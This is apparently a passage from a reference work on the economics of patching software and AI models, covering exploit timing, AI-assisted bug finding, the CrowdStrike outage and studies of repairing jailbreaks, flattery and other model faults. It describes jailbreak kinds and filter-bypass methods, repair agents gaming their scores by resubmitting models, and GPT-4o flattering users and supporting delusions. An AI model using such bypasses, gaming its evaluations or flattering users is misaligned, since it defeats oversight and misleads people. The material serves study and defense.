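The cost models count the share of copies that eventually get a patch. For a vulnerability, the share that has the patch when attacks begin matters more, and attacks have been starting sooner. Mandiant, Google's business for investigating break-ins, measures the time from a patch's release to the first known attack. The average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Mandiant's estimate for 2025 is −7 days.

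A negative figure means that, on average, attacks came before the patch. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reads this as a sign that exploitation now routinely precedes the patch, but the average does not show how often it does. If attackers used half of the vulnerabilities 30 days before the patch and the other half 16 days after it, the average would also be −7, and quick patching would still protect people from half of them. For the rest, the patch would come too late however many customers installed it, and only fewer faults at release or other defenses around the program would help.

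The average also covers only vulnerabilities that attackers used, and these are few. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) counts 146 newly disclosed serious vulnerabilities with confirmed attacks in 2025, up from 71 the year before. That is 0.8 percent of disclosures, compared with less than 0.1 percent in 2022. The median time from the publication of a vulnerability to its appearance on CISA's list fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 in a year, and the mean from 61.0 to 28.5, though some of this fall may come from CISA working faster. Four weeks after a typical vulnerability is listed, a third of its instances are still open.

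Verizon's 2026 study found that attackers got in more often through vulnerabilities than with stolen passwords, for the first time in nearly twenty years. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that the researchers blame slow patching more than AI, though they expect new models to make things worse. Kutscher likewise does not see 2025 as the year when AI directly caused breaches, and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. Both judgments rest mostly on break-ins from 2025, and the AI tools that found and exploited faults in 2026 were considerably better.

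### AI tools on both sides of the patch

Attackers can compare a program before and after a patch to find the fault it fixed, then attack people who have not updated. This used to take expert work. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains that published fixes seldom gave attackers enough detail to reproduce a fault, so many attacks began only after a researcher released a working demonstration.

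*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents, which are models that can use tools and work through many steps on their own, can find and exploit a vulnerability by comparing the old and new versions of a program. Its 100 tasks came from real vulnerabilities in 53 open-source projects. The agents received both versions as users would, without the source code or any description of the fault. The best agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, found the fault in 88 tasks and broke into a test server in 20. Of two agents built on other companies' models, one found the fault in 85 tasks and broke in 6 times, while the other found it in 64 and never broke in.

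The researchers also gave the best agent 20 of the tasks without the patched version. It succeeded in two, compared with five when it had the patch. The difference is small but in the expected direction. When they turned on the standard protections that compilers can build into a program, the agent succeeded in only 2 of the 20 tasks it had solved before. They ran the main experiments with the models' safeguards off, under special access programs, so the results show what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get from them. It is no longer very hard to find out what a patch repaired, but it is still hard to turn that knowledge into a working attack, at least against a well-protected program.

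Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that measures AI progress, ran a similar test on Mozilla's Firefox browser. Thomas reports in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that they asked GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, to build attacks from the information available when each version came out, and that it compromised six versions by combining several faults. Mozilla has since fixed the only one of these faults that was previously unknown. This was a laboratory test, but real attackers can also download GLM 5.3.

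Defenders have gained from the same tools, and Mozilla has published the best record of it. Its early trials with older models produced too many false alarms to be useful. Its engineers then let the models write and run test cases, so that each report came with a demonstration of the failure. Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then led to 271 in Firefox 150, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of the 271 faults as high in severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It describes one fault that had been in the browser for 15 years and another for 20.

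In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 security faults, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Of these, outsiders had reported 41 and Mozilla had found another 111 by various means. A high severity rating does not mean that an attacker could have used the fault, because Mozilla infers severity from the kind of crash and does not usually build the attack. Mozilla also notes that a single fault is seldom enough to take over the browser. Its engineers saw the models try and fail to use a route that an earlier change in Firefox's design had closed.

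Searching for faults now takes little human effort, but people still have to make the repairs. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort in those months, and others checked the reports and managed the releases. A volunteer project with three maintainers could use the same model and get a list of faults that it had no time to fix.

Mozilla argues that the faults are finite and that defenders can now find them all. Half a year later there was little sign that they were running out. Firefox 159, released on 27 October 2026, two weeks after Firefox 158, fixed 167 vulnerabilities, 108 of them of high severity, according to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026). OpenAI had reported 41 of the 167. Those 167 fixes amount to about 12 a day between the two releases, against 14 a day in April. The comparison is rough, and Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026)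 warn in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that public counts are a poor measure of security. Mozilla now lists each fault its own staff find instead of grouping them, as it used to, and other companies need not list theirs at all. Some of the faults may also come from new code.

This reference's calculations extend the worked example in Roy and Bagchi's model. If the testers found faults twice as fast for the same wages, the best release date would move from week 16.7 to week 13.4, and the faults left at release would fall from 311 to 188. If attackers' AI tools also doubled the cost of each fault that users meet, the best date would be week 15.7, with 118 faults left. That is still slightly earlier than in the original example, and with fewer faults.

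Mozilla has tried to limit how much its own patches help attackers. It normally keeps detailed fault reports private for several months after the fix, to protect users who are slow to update. It has released new versions more often since September 2026, and in October it announced that it would spread out certain fixes. An attacker usually has to break into the process that displays a web page and then break out of the compartment that confines it. If Mozilla waits to publish the fix for one barrier until most people have installed the fix for the other, attackers don't get clues to the flaws in both while most people still use the old version.

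Waiting leaves the second fault in the browser for longer, and someone may already know about it. Whether the plan helps depends on whether attackers learn more from patches than from their own searches. As tools get better at finding faults without clues, hiding the clues will help less.

### Fixes that fail

A seller pays to write a faulty patch and bears further costs when users meet the fault. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2011) examined samples of post-release repairs in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. Between 14.8 and 24.4 percent of the repairs were wrong and affected users. Of the wrong repairs, 43 percent led to crashes, hangs, corrupted data or security problems. Repairs were most often wrong, at 39 percent, for faults that depend on the timing of several processes running at once. More than a quarter of the wrong repairs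 came from developers who had never worked on the files involved.

The earlier calculation, in which one repair in five introduced a new fault, therefore used a realistic rate for complex software. The rate was slightly pessimistic, because some of the wrong repairs in the study only left part of the old fault in place. The samples come from operating systems, which are among the hardest programs to repair, and were taken before automatic tests of every change became common.

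Incomplete security fixes are especially useful to attackers, because the patch shows them where the software is still flawed. Maddie Stone (2022) of Google's Project Zero, which studies vulnerabilities that attackers use before a patch exists, reviewed the 18 such cases known from the first half of 2022. At least nine were variants of vulnerabilities that the seller had already patched, and more thorough fixes would have prevented them. In several, the seller had blocked only the reported attack and left the underlying fault in place. A seller who has to publish a fix within days will often prefer that kind, so pressure to patch quickly can lower the quality of the patch.

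### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American security company, stopped about 8.5 million Windows computers. The update was for Falcon, a program that watches for attacks from deep inside the operating system. CrowdStrike tests new versions of Falcon at length and lets customers stay one or two versions behind. But it sent descriptions of new attack methods to all customers at once, several times a day, because late descriptions are of little use.

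CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, explains how the update failed. The descriptions of one type could refer to 21 items of information, but the program supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for months, because every earlier description left the twenty-first item open to any value. The one sent out at 04:09 UTC on 19 July required a particular value, so the program tried to read an item that did not exist. Because the program ran inside the operating system, Windows crashed too. An automatic checker had approved the description because it was also built for 21 items.

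CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, in airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters. Withdrawing the update did not help most of them, because they crashed again on every start before they could connect to receive a repair. Technicians had to go from machine to machine, starting each one in a special mode and deleting the faulty file. Many machines also needed a recovery key because their disks were encrypted. CrowdStrike reported 97 percent of its Windows systems back online six days later. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated the direct losses of the 500 largest US companies at $5.4 billion.

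In the cost models, wide reach always helps the seller, but here it determined the size of the accident. When an update reaches every copy within an hour, any faults in it do too, before anyone can act on the first complaints.

The usual precaution is to send an update to a small group first. Suppose a share p of all updates disables the computers that receive them, at a loss of L each, and each hour without the update costs c per computer in added risk of attack. If the seller waits h hours after the first group, and a bad update always shows itself in that time, then sending the update in two stages is cheaper exactly when

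p × L > c × h

The size of the first group does not affect this comparison. If one update in 10,000 is bad and a dead computer costs $600 to revive, the expected loss from a bad update is 6 cents per computer. Waiting an hour is then worthwhile unless that hour of exposure to attack costs more than 6 cents per computer, and very few descriptions of attacks would justify an estimate that high. If CrowdStrike had started with 1 percent of the affected machines, the accident would have disabled about 85,000 of them. The company has since introduced staged release for these updates and lets customers decide when to install them.

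The formula assumes that bad updates are as obvious as a crashed computer. If an update made a hosted AI model slightly more willing to agree with mistaken users, no one would notice while only a small first group had it, and the developer would then release it to everyone. A rollback would still work once someone noticed, because the fault would not prevent the developer from restoring the earlier version.

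### Whether the ability to patch lowers quality at launch

The release models predict that a seller who can patch will ship more faults. Video games are a natural place to look because players complain loudly and publishers release updates in public. Lin, Bezemer and Hassan (2017), in *Studying the urgent updates of popular games on the Steam platform*, studied the 50 most popular games on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games. They counted an update as urgent if it came out on the same day as another, came out sooner than the game's usual update cycle would suggest, or was called a hotfix by its developers. Games with frequent updates had a higher proportion of same-day updates than games with a traditional schedule of larger, rarer updates, but the proportions of the other two kinds of urgent update did not differ.

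A same-day update often repairs the update before it, so the result is consistent with the idea that developers check their work less when they can soon ship another update. But there are other explanations. Games with frequent updates are often played online, where one fault can spoil the game for everybody and needs fixing immediately. Their developers also have more chances to make a mistake, and a team that responds to complaints within hours would have the same update history as one that tests too little.

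Update notes give more detail on what goes wrong. Truelove, Santana de Almeida and Ahmed (2021), in *We'll Fix It in Post*, classified 12,122 repairs in 723 updates of 30 popular Steam games. The most common faults were wrong or missing information on the screen. Crashes were the faults that most often came back after developers had announced a fix, and developers treated them as more severe. Game developers surveyed linked persistent faults to difficulties in testing, poor code and trouble reproducing what players reported. The same obstacles made user reports expensive in August and Niculescu's model.

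Neither study can show that patching lowers quality at launch, because both covered only games that could be patched. Repair counts also rise when developers are diligent, so a game with 400 repairs was not necessarily worse at launch than one with 40.

When a carmaker recalls a model, owners have to bring their cars to a workshop, and by US government estimates at least a quarter never do. Repairing cars by software over a mobile connection replaces the carmaker's cost per car with a fixed cost. In the small market model, large carmakers would then begin to behave like software firms and launch cars with more faults.

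Sending repairs over the internet helps them reach more products, but does not ensure that they work. In December 2023, Tesla recalled just over two million cars in the United States because Autopilot, a system that steers and brakes while the driver watches the road, did too little to stop drivers from looking away. The company sent the repair over the internet, and it reached nearly every car. Four months later, the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate, after 20 crashes of cars that had received it. Part of the repair took effect only if the owner switched it on, and drivers could easily reverse it.

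Recall statistics are also poor evidence of what carmakers do before launch. US law counts a software update that fixes a safety defect as a recall, even if it is installed remotely. When a recall costs little, a carmaker has less reason to dispute it, so the number of recalls can rise while the cars improve. The first carmakers to repair cars remotely were also new companies whose cars contained unusually large amounts of software, so they might have had more faults at launch anyway.

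No study appears to have compared the launch quality of similar products from before and after patching became possible. Console games would suit such a study. Publishers of cartridge and early disc games could correct a mistake only by manufacturing the game again, until consoles with an internet connection and a hard disk let them release patches in the mid-2000s. Old games still run, so testers could play games from both periods as first sold and count the failures per hour.

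Games grew far larger and more complex in the same years, so the count would need a comparison group, such as games for portable consoles that went online later. Publishers also now finish the disc weeks before launch and use that time to write a first-day patch. Counting from the disc alone would make modern games look worse than they were for players with a connection, while counting from the patched version would make them look better than they were for players without one.

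A study that counted only the faults at launch would also fail to test the other half of the prediction, that users of a patched product meet fewer faults over its lifetime. To find out whether buyers gain or lose from patching, researchers would have to follow each product until people stopped using it and count the failures its users ran into, including those on copies that nobody updated.

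## Experiments on repairing AI models after release

A code patch removes an identified fault, such as a line in a tax program that mishandles foreign income. An AI model rarely has such a line, because its behavior comes from billions of weights acting together, and the weights that produce a dangerous answer also produce harmless ones. Developers can make a dangerous answer less likely or block it before the user sees it, but they have to ask the model more questions to find out whether the repair worked.

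Most experiments on repairing released AI models concern the second of the five conditions for selling first and fixing later, that someone can make a sound fix cheaply. They provide little evidence about the third, that the fix reaches the copies in use, because the developer of a hosted model runs every copy.

### Ways to repair a hosted model

The quickest repair is to rewrite the standing instructions that accompany every request. This costs almost nothing and takes effect for all users at once, but it is often weak. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, added the sentence "Generate safe responses" to requests and found that small open models produced only marginally less toxic text. An instruction to be fair and unbiased did little to reduce gender bias. Larger models probably follow instructions more closely, but an instruction may then change answers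 that needed no repair. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that an edit made to fix one problem can make the product worse in other ways, and that many small edits can add up to a large change. It recommends keeping a record of every version and running the full set of tests before each change.

An outer filter is a separate, usually much smaller model that checks requests, answers or both and blocks the harmful ones. The fault stays in the main model. A developer can retrain the filter without changing the main model, so the repair cannot make the main model worse at mathematics, for example. The filter can only withhold answers, sometimes harmless ones, and it uses some computing power on every request.

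Further training changes the model's weights. It adds no cost to each request and may prevent a failure even when a prompt is worded in a way nobody anticipated. But it can change any other behavior, so the developer has to test the whole model again.

A rollback removes only the faults that the new version introduced, so it doesn't help with a weakness that every version shares. It also brings back any faults that the new version had fixed.

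| Repair | Time needed | Main cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions | Minutes to hours | Possible changes to other answers | Failures that the model can avoid when told to |
| Outer filter | About a day in the fastest reported case, days or weeks by hand | Computing on every request, harmless requests refused | Failures similar to the examples it learned from |
| Further training | Days, including tests | Testing the whole model again | Possibly the whole kind of failure, if the training generalizes |
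| Rollback | Minutes, if the old version is still running | Loss of the new version's improvements | Faults that came with the new version |

The times for instructions and rollbacks are rough estimates. Researchers have published far more experiments on filters and training.

### Repair from a single example

A jailbreak is a request worded to get past a model's safeguards. Developers have tried for years to build models that resist every jailbreak, but attackers have publicly broken some of the best defenses within hours of their release. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed watching for new jailbreaks and blocking each kind soon after it appears.

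Researchers tested repairs against six known kinds of attack on three models. For each kind, the defender saw one successful example. A language model then wrote 1,000 variations of it, aimed at other harmful requests, and the defender used these to update the defense. Of the five update methods compared, retraining the filter that screens requests worked best. It cut the success rate of the kinds of attack the filter was trained on by 99.6 percent, and that of altered versions it was not trained on by 93.6 percent.

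After the repair, 0.4 percent of the original success rate remains for the original form of the attack and 6.4 percent for the altered form, which is 16 times as much. If an attack had worked half the time before the repair, the original form would now succeed about once in 500 tries and the altered form about once in 31, few enough for an attacker to make easily with an automatic tool.

Most of the gain came from the generated variations. Without them, 12 percent of attacks, counting both seen and altered forms, got through the retrained filter, compared with about 1.3 percent with 1,000 variations. A simpler method, in which a language model wrote text patterns to block, did almost as well on the attacks it had seen but considerably worse on the altered ones. Every method also made the models refuse more harmless requests, though retraining the filter added very few such refusals.

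This is good evidence that a developer can make a repair with little effort once someone has found the failure, but weaker evidence that the repair will last, because the researchers made the altered attacks themselves and did not design them to beat the updated filter. Peng and colleagues also assume that the developer can recognize a successful jailbreak after the answer has gone out. They conclude that rapid response suits failures that each do little harm, but may be inadequate if a single answer could do a great deal.

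Later work tried to detect attacks automatically. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that looks for requests unlike those in its training data and then learns from them. The filter reached its best defense against new kinds of attack after a median of two updates, with a range of 2 to 38, while an ordinary filter given the same updates needed a median of four. These counts measure how much each filter had to learn but exclude the time someone took to collect the examples.

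### A filter repaired in live use

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of rapid repair in a commercial product. It describes how Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has updated a filter that protects other firms' AI models since April 2026. Staff first confirm that a new kind of attack or harmful request is getting through, and collect at least 30 examples. AI models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and check them for mistakes. The system runs the current filter on these examples and keeps all those it gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, plus some of the easy ones. It then trains a new filter on the examples it kept and those from all earlier repairs.

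Staff spend about two hours on a repair, which takes 16 to 24 hours in total. Repairing a weakness by hand used to take them 40 to 90 hours. Between April and June 2026 the system repaired 14 of 15 weaknesses without further help. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little available text, and staff took over.

Ming and colleagues score each filter by its F1, which counts both harmful requests missed and harmless ones blocked:

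F1 = 100 × 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of harmful requests that the filter blocks, FP the number of harmless ones it blocks, and FN the number of harmful ones it lets through. A new filter goes into service if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If it falls short, the system trains it further or writes new examples. Every new filter starts from the same base model, so the company can discard a bad one and keep the previous version unchanged.

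The researchers tested the filter against three kinds of jailbreak in two ways. One test used requests from Sangfor's own customers. The other used attacks published by other researchers, none of which the filter had been trained on.

| Kind of jailbreak | Customers' requests, before and after all six repairs | Published attacks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 → 96.2 | 74.8 → 94.0 |
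| Role-play | 84.1 → 97.9 | 82.2 → 97.1 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0 → 97.0 | 71.5 → 92.4 |

The filter did slightly worse on the published attacks, but the repairs clearly carried over to them. Scores on six general tests stayed within about three points of their original values. One repair also helped honest users. The original filter blocked 67 percent of harmless role-play requests, while the version trained on role-play blocked 1.7 percent and caught as many harmful ones.

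These are the company's own figures. The system handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it does not cover attacks spread over a long conversation. Local policy also partly determines what counts as a fault. One repair trained the filter to block misinformation about territorial sovereignty, a category that could include opinions people are free to express elsewhere.

The 16 hours begin once staff have a confirmed failure. Suppose a repair by hand takes 65 hours. If staff notice the failure after one day, automatic repair shortens the total exposure from 89 hours to 40. If they notice it after 30 days, the total falls from 785 hours to 736, or by 6 percent. The repair system also searches customers' traffic for clusters of unfamiliar requests, which should help staff notice failures sooner, but Ming and colleagues do not report how long new threats went unnoticed. They compared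 their system with AdaptiveGuard on two kinds of harmful request that look like ordinary text. AdaptiveGuard's detector never reacted to these requests, so its filter learned nothing from them and scored 18.8 on one of the two kinds.

### What a filter costs its users

Anthropic published an early version of its own filter in January 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the filter increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and led to 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. Even this small increase matters because very few users ask for help with weapons. If one conversation in 10,000 were such an attempt, the filter would wrongly refuse 38 harmless conversations for each attempt it might stop.

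Testers later got past this kind of filter in two ways, by hiding a request among harmless text and by having the model disguise its answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) responded with a filter that reads the answer together with the request. Testers had found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the older design, and they found 2 in 226,000 against the new one, a little less than half the rate. These counts are small enough that the difference could be chance. If the new filter had been no better than the old, testers would have found about four weaknesses on average in that many attempts, and by this reference's calculation they would have found two or fewer about a fifth of the time. A two-stage version that uses less computation had 5 weaknesses in 569,000 attempts, which is somewhat firmer evidence for the same improvement.

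The new design at first needed 50 percent more computation than the old one. The final version reduced that total by a factor of 40 by reading the main model's internal signals, which are already computed, and sending only suspicious exchanges to a stronger filter. If the older filter's 23.7 percent overhead is a fair starting point, the final version adds about 1 percent. It flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic, or five harmless conversations for each attempt in the example above.

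In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a single method that made the protected model answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected one. Such tests can miss weaknesses, though. The two-stage version also withstood the testers in the company's reward program, but experts outside the program broke it with automated tools and a lot of effort.

A year passed between the two publications. A developer can block one new jailbreak within a day, but repairing a weakness in the filter's design may take much longer.

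### Further training by automated researchers

A filter does little against a model that agrees with its users' mistakes, because its answers don't look dangerous. Fixing such a model usually requires further training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to repair ten failures in small open models, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks.

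For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier results, wrote a training program, ran it for about 30 minutes on one processor and submitted the model for scoring. The agents cost about $4 an hour each, so a full search cost at most about $960, not counting the processors.

The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

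closed = (score after training − score before)/(1 − score before)

A method that raised a score from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fraction closed over three to five tests, so a method that showed no improvement on one test scored zero, regardless of its results on the others. The evaluation also rejected methods that significantly lowered results in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

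For all ten failures, the best method improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The repairs also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents worked toward only one test, the repair did not generalize. A developer who trains a model until it passes the test that exposed a fault may therefore have repaired little beyond that test.

In a further experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. The agent had to address all ten failures at once, and the researchers rejected repairs that significantly worsened any of them or made the model refuse more harmless requests. After training on about 2,400 examples, the repaired model scored 65 percent on a scale where the released version scored 72.

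These results make further training look much cheaper than most people would have expected, but all ten failures were well known and already had good tests. A fault that first appears after release is usually unfamiliar and has no good tests, and someone has to work out what it is before an agent can search for a repair. Chen and colleagues also note that they measured only a few abilities and did not check whether the repairs would survive extensive later training on other tasks. Their monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, so any automatic repair needs a test that the repairing agent cannot influence.

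### Harmless requests refused and other behavior made worse

A model that refuses everything would pass any test that contains only harmful requests. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tests for this kind of false repair. The researchers put 15,314 prompts, most of them harmful, to eight open models and selected 50 confirmed failures for each. They had a language model write 29 variations of each failed request. Nineteen asked for the same harmful thing in other words, with other spelling or in another language. Five had the same form but a harmless purpose. The other five used the dangerous words innocently, so if the original concerned a poison, one might ask how hospitals treat poisoning.

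They used this to test four kinds of steering, which repairs a model by adjusting its internal signals while it runs, without changing its weights. The table shows their published results, averaged over the four models they compared. The last column is the change in score on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge.

| Repair | Harmful requests refused | Harmless variations answered | Change in general knowledge, in points |
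|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 98% | – |
| AlphaSteer | 80% | 90% | −7.0 |
| AdaSteer | 85% | 83% | −6.0 |
| AST | 90% | 52% | −16.5 |
| CAST | 73% | 80% | −1.3 |

AST blocked the most harmful requests, but it also made the models refuse nearly half of the harmless variations. On one model, CAST lowered the knowledge test score by only 0.07 points, but the share of harmless variations that the model answered fell by 26 points. A developer who checked the repair only against a general test would have missed the second drop.

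The variations are the harmless requests that are hardest to tell apart from harmful ones, so ordinary users would notice far fewer refusals. But the people who ask such questions are often nurses, chemists or security staff with good reasons. Canesse and colleagues also treat each failure and the requests close to it separately. A developer who repairs hundreds of failures may lose a few harmless answers around each one, and they do not establish how those losses add up.

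*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) found that rewriting selected training answers to strengthen refusal in one open model made it resist harmful requests more often, but also refuse harmless ones more often.

A repair can also damage behavior that seems unrelated to the fault. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) found that training a model to make up fewer facts can weaken its refusal of harmful requests, because the two behaviors depend partly on the same components. Programmers can look up dependencies like this in ordinary software, but researchers have to find them in a model by experiment.

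Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied a common kind of training that teaches a model to answer consistently when asked the same question several times or in several forms. They applied seven versions of it to 108 models that they had deliberately given one of four faults. The training usually reduced reward hacking, which means exploiting loopholes in a task instead of doing it, but usually increased flattery. Depending on the version, flattery fell in only 12 to 42 percent of runs.

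Some of these methods draw several answers, pick the one with the highest score, such as the model's own confidence, and train on it. Suppose 30 percent of a model's answers flatter the user, and the method draws three answers and picks one. If flattering answers always score highest, they make up 1 − 0.7³, or 66 percent, of the picked answers. If they always score lowest, they make up 0.3³, or 3 percent. Africa and Mani prove that, in general, picking by score makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers have it more often, and less common if they have it less often. In their experiments, picking contributed to the rise in flattery, but much of the reduction in other faults appeared even when the models trained on their own answers without selection.

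*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 121 further-trained versions of one open model and 92 of another. Average risk scores rose in many categories, even when the training task was not harmful, but both models became safer in the copyright category. The direction and size of the change varied so much between versions that the average is a poor guide to any one of them.

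In the study of operating systems described earlier, 15 to 24 percent of repairs were wrong. No comparable figure seems to exist for AI models in use, and it would be hard to measure, since researchers would first have to agree on how many harmless answers a model can stop giving before a repair counts as wrong.

### Repairs that customers must install

When a model's weights are open, its developer again faces the problem of getting repairs to customers who run their own copies. Arif and colleagues designed a repair that a developer could send to these customers. It is a sequence of numbers, equivalent to 50 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), that goes in front of every request. For a model with 7 billion weights, it contains about 200,000 numbers, or 0.003 percent of the model's size.

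The developer keeps the model's weights fixed and trains these numbers to make the model imitate a safer one. On toxic language, gender bias and harmful requests, the repaired models came close to the safer models they imitated. They did much better than models given a plain written instruction, and about as well as models with an add-on containing 200 times as many numbers.

Delivery would therefore be easy, but the experiment did not involve any customers. Someone at a hospital who runs an open model would have to hear about the repair, trust it and install it, and the studies of ordinary software show that many people never get that far. Many customers have also trained their copies further, and a repair made for the original weights may not work on those. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) advises developers to plan for many possible modified versions instead of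 a single model. People who want the model to misbehave can leave the repair out.

### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

Developers who cannot repair copies of a model after release can try to build in safeguards that the holders of those copies cannot remove, but so far these have not held up well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that malicious users can disable safeguards by training a model further on harmful examples, and that nobody knows how well the newer defenses work against real attackers. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the usual safeguards typically fail across the full range of changes that holders can make, including further training, compressing a model and merging it with another.

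Some researchers try to make models forget dangerous knowledge in a way that resists relearning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best of these methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile training when other researchers test them. A step is one small adjustment of the model's weights, and ordinary training runs often take many thousands. These methods may stop a casual user, but a determined group with modest equipment can keep training until they fail.

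Results from different studies are hard to compare because each team chooses its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to solve this by applying a common set of tests to 21 open models under nine kinds of tampering. Until researchers agree on such tests, a claim that a safeguard lasts mostly means that it lasted against the attacks its inventors tried.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes filtering dangerous material out of the data before the model first trains on it. Most safeguards train a model not to reveal dangerous knowledge, so removing them exposes it. A model that never trained on the material lacks that knowledge, and anyone who wants to add it must supply the material. Filtering is probably the most promising approach for knowledge that is rare and hard to collect. It would do less against skills such as programming, which a model learns from harmless text, or against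 a user who puts the missing documents into the request.

Filtering also has to happen before training. If someone discovers after release that the filter missed a subject, the developer can only fix this by training a new model from scratch, and copies already released keep what they learned. Filtering reduces the need for later repairs but doesn't make them easier.

### Testing the worst case before publishing weights

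OpenAI took a different approach when it published the gpt-oss models in August 2025, trying to find out how dangerous they could become if someone tried to misuse them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained private versions to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and computer attacks. They gave the biology version web search, trained the other on security exercises, and compared both with other models.

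The trained versions did worse than OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had rated below "High", the level at which its safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and agreed that the larger gpt-oss model had not reached that level in either field. On most biology tests, another open model already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase what open models can do in biology, and the results contributed to the decision to release it.

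This experiment does not depend on any safeguard lasting. If the most dangerous version anyone can make is still not very dangerous, it matters less that the developer cannot repair copies people already have. The experiment is therefore a better test for open-weight models than measuring how often the published model refuses harmful requests, since anyone with the weights can change how often it refuses.

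However, OpenAI evaluated its own model, and the result depends on how hard its researchers tried. They had strong training tools, probably better than most attackers have today. But the test measured what skilled people could do in 2025, and people will still have the weights in five years, when training methods will be better and other programs may supply what the model lacks.

The comparison with other open models also becomes weaker if every developer relies on it, because a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, can add up to a large increase in capability.

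## Case reports: AI systems changed, limited or withdrawn

The experiments on repairing AI models all began with a known failure. In released systems, finding a failure can take longer than repairing it, and someone other than the developer may notice it first. The seven cases below date from April 2024 to November 2026. Much of the evidence comes from the companies involved, which hold the records but also have an interest in how the events are presented.

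### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version began to flatter users, a fault AI developers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

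The update began reaching users on Thursday 24 April and reached the last of them on Friday. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems.

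OpenAI traced the model's flattery to its training process, which scores answers in several ways and makes high-scoring ones more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

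None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on release measured flattery, and their results looked good. A small group of users tried the new version and liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' opinion and launched it, a decision it later called wrong.

The trial with users was misleading because it measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and the model had just been trained to earn them, so the fault raised the score. Unlike a crash, the fault pleased the first users who received it, and a longer trial would probably have produced only more approval.

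The rollback removed the fault but could not undo any harm from earlier conversations. Someone the model encouraged on Saturday to quit a job may have done so before Monday. OpenAI's account contains no estimate of such harm.

OpenAI has since added tests for flattery to its release checks. It also promised to block a launch over a model's behavior even when user trials look good, and to let volunteers try some updates early. It had not announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle. GPT-4o had already received five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in less than a year. The models of release timing have a single release date, but a hosted model is released again with every such update, and each can introduce a new fault.

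### Claude Fable 5 and the export order

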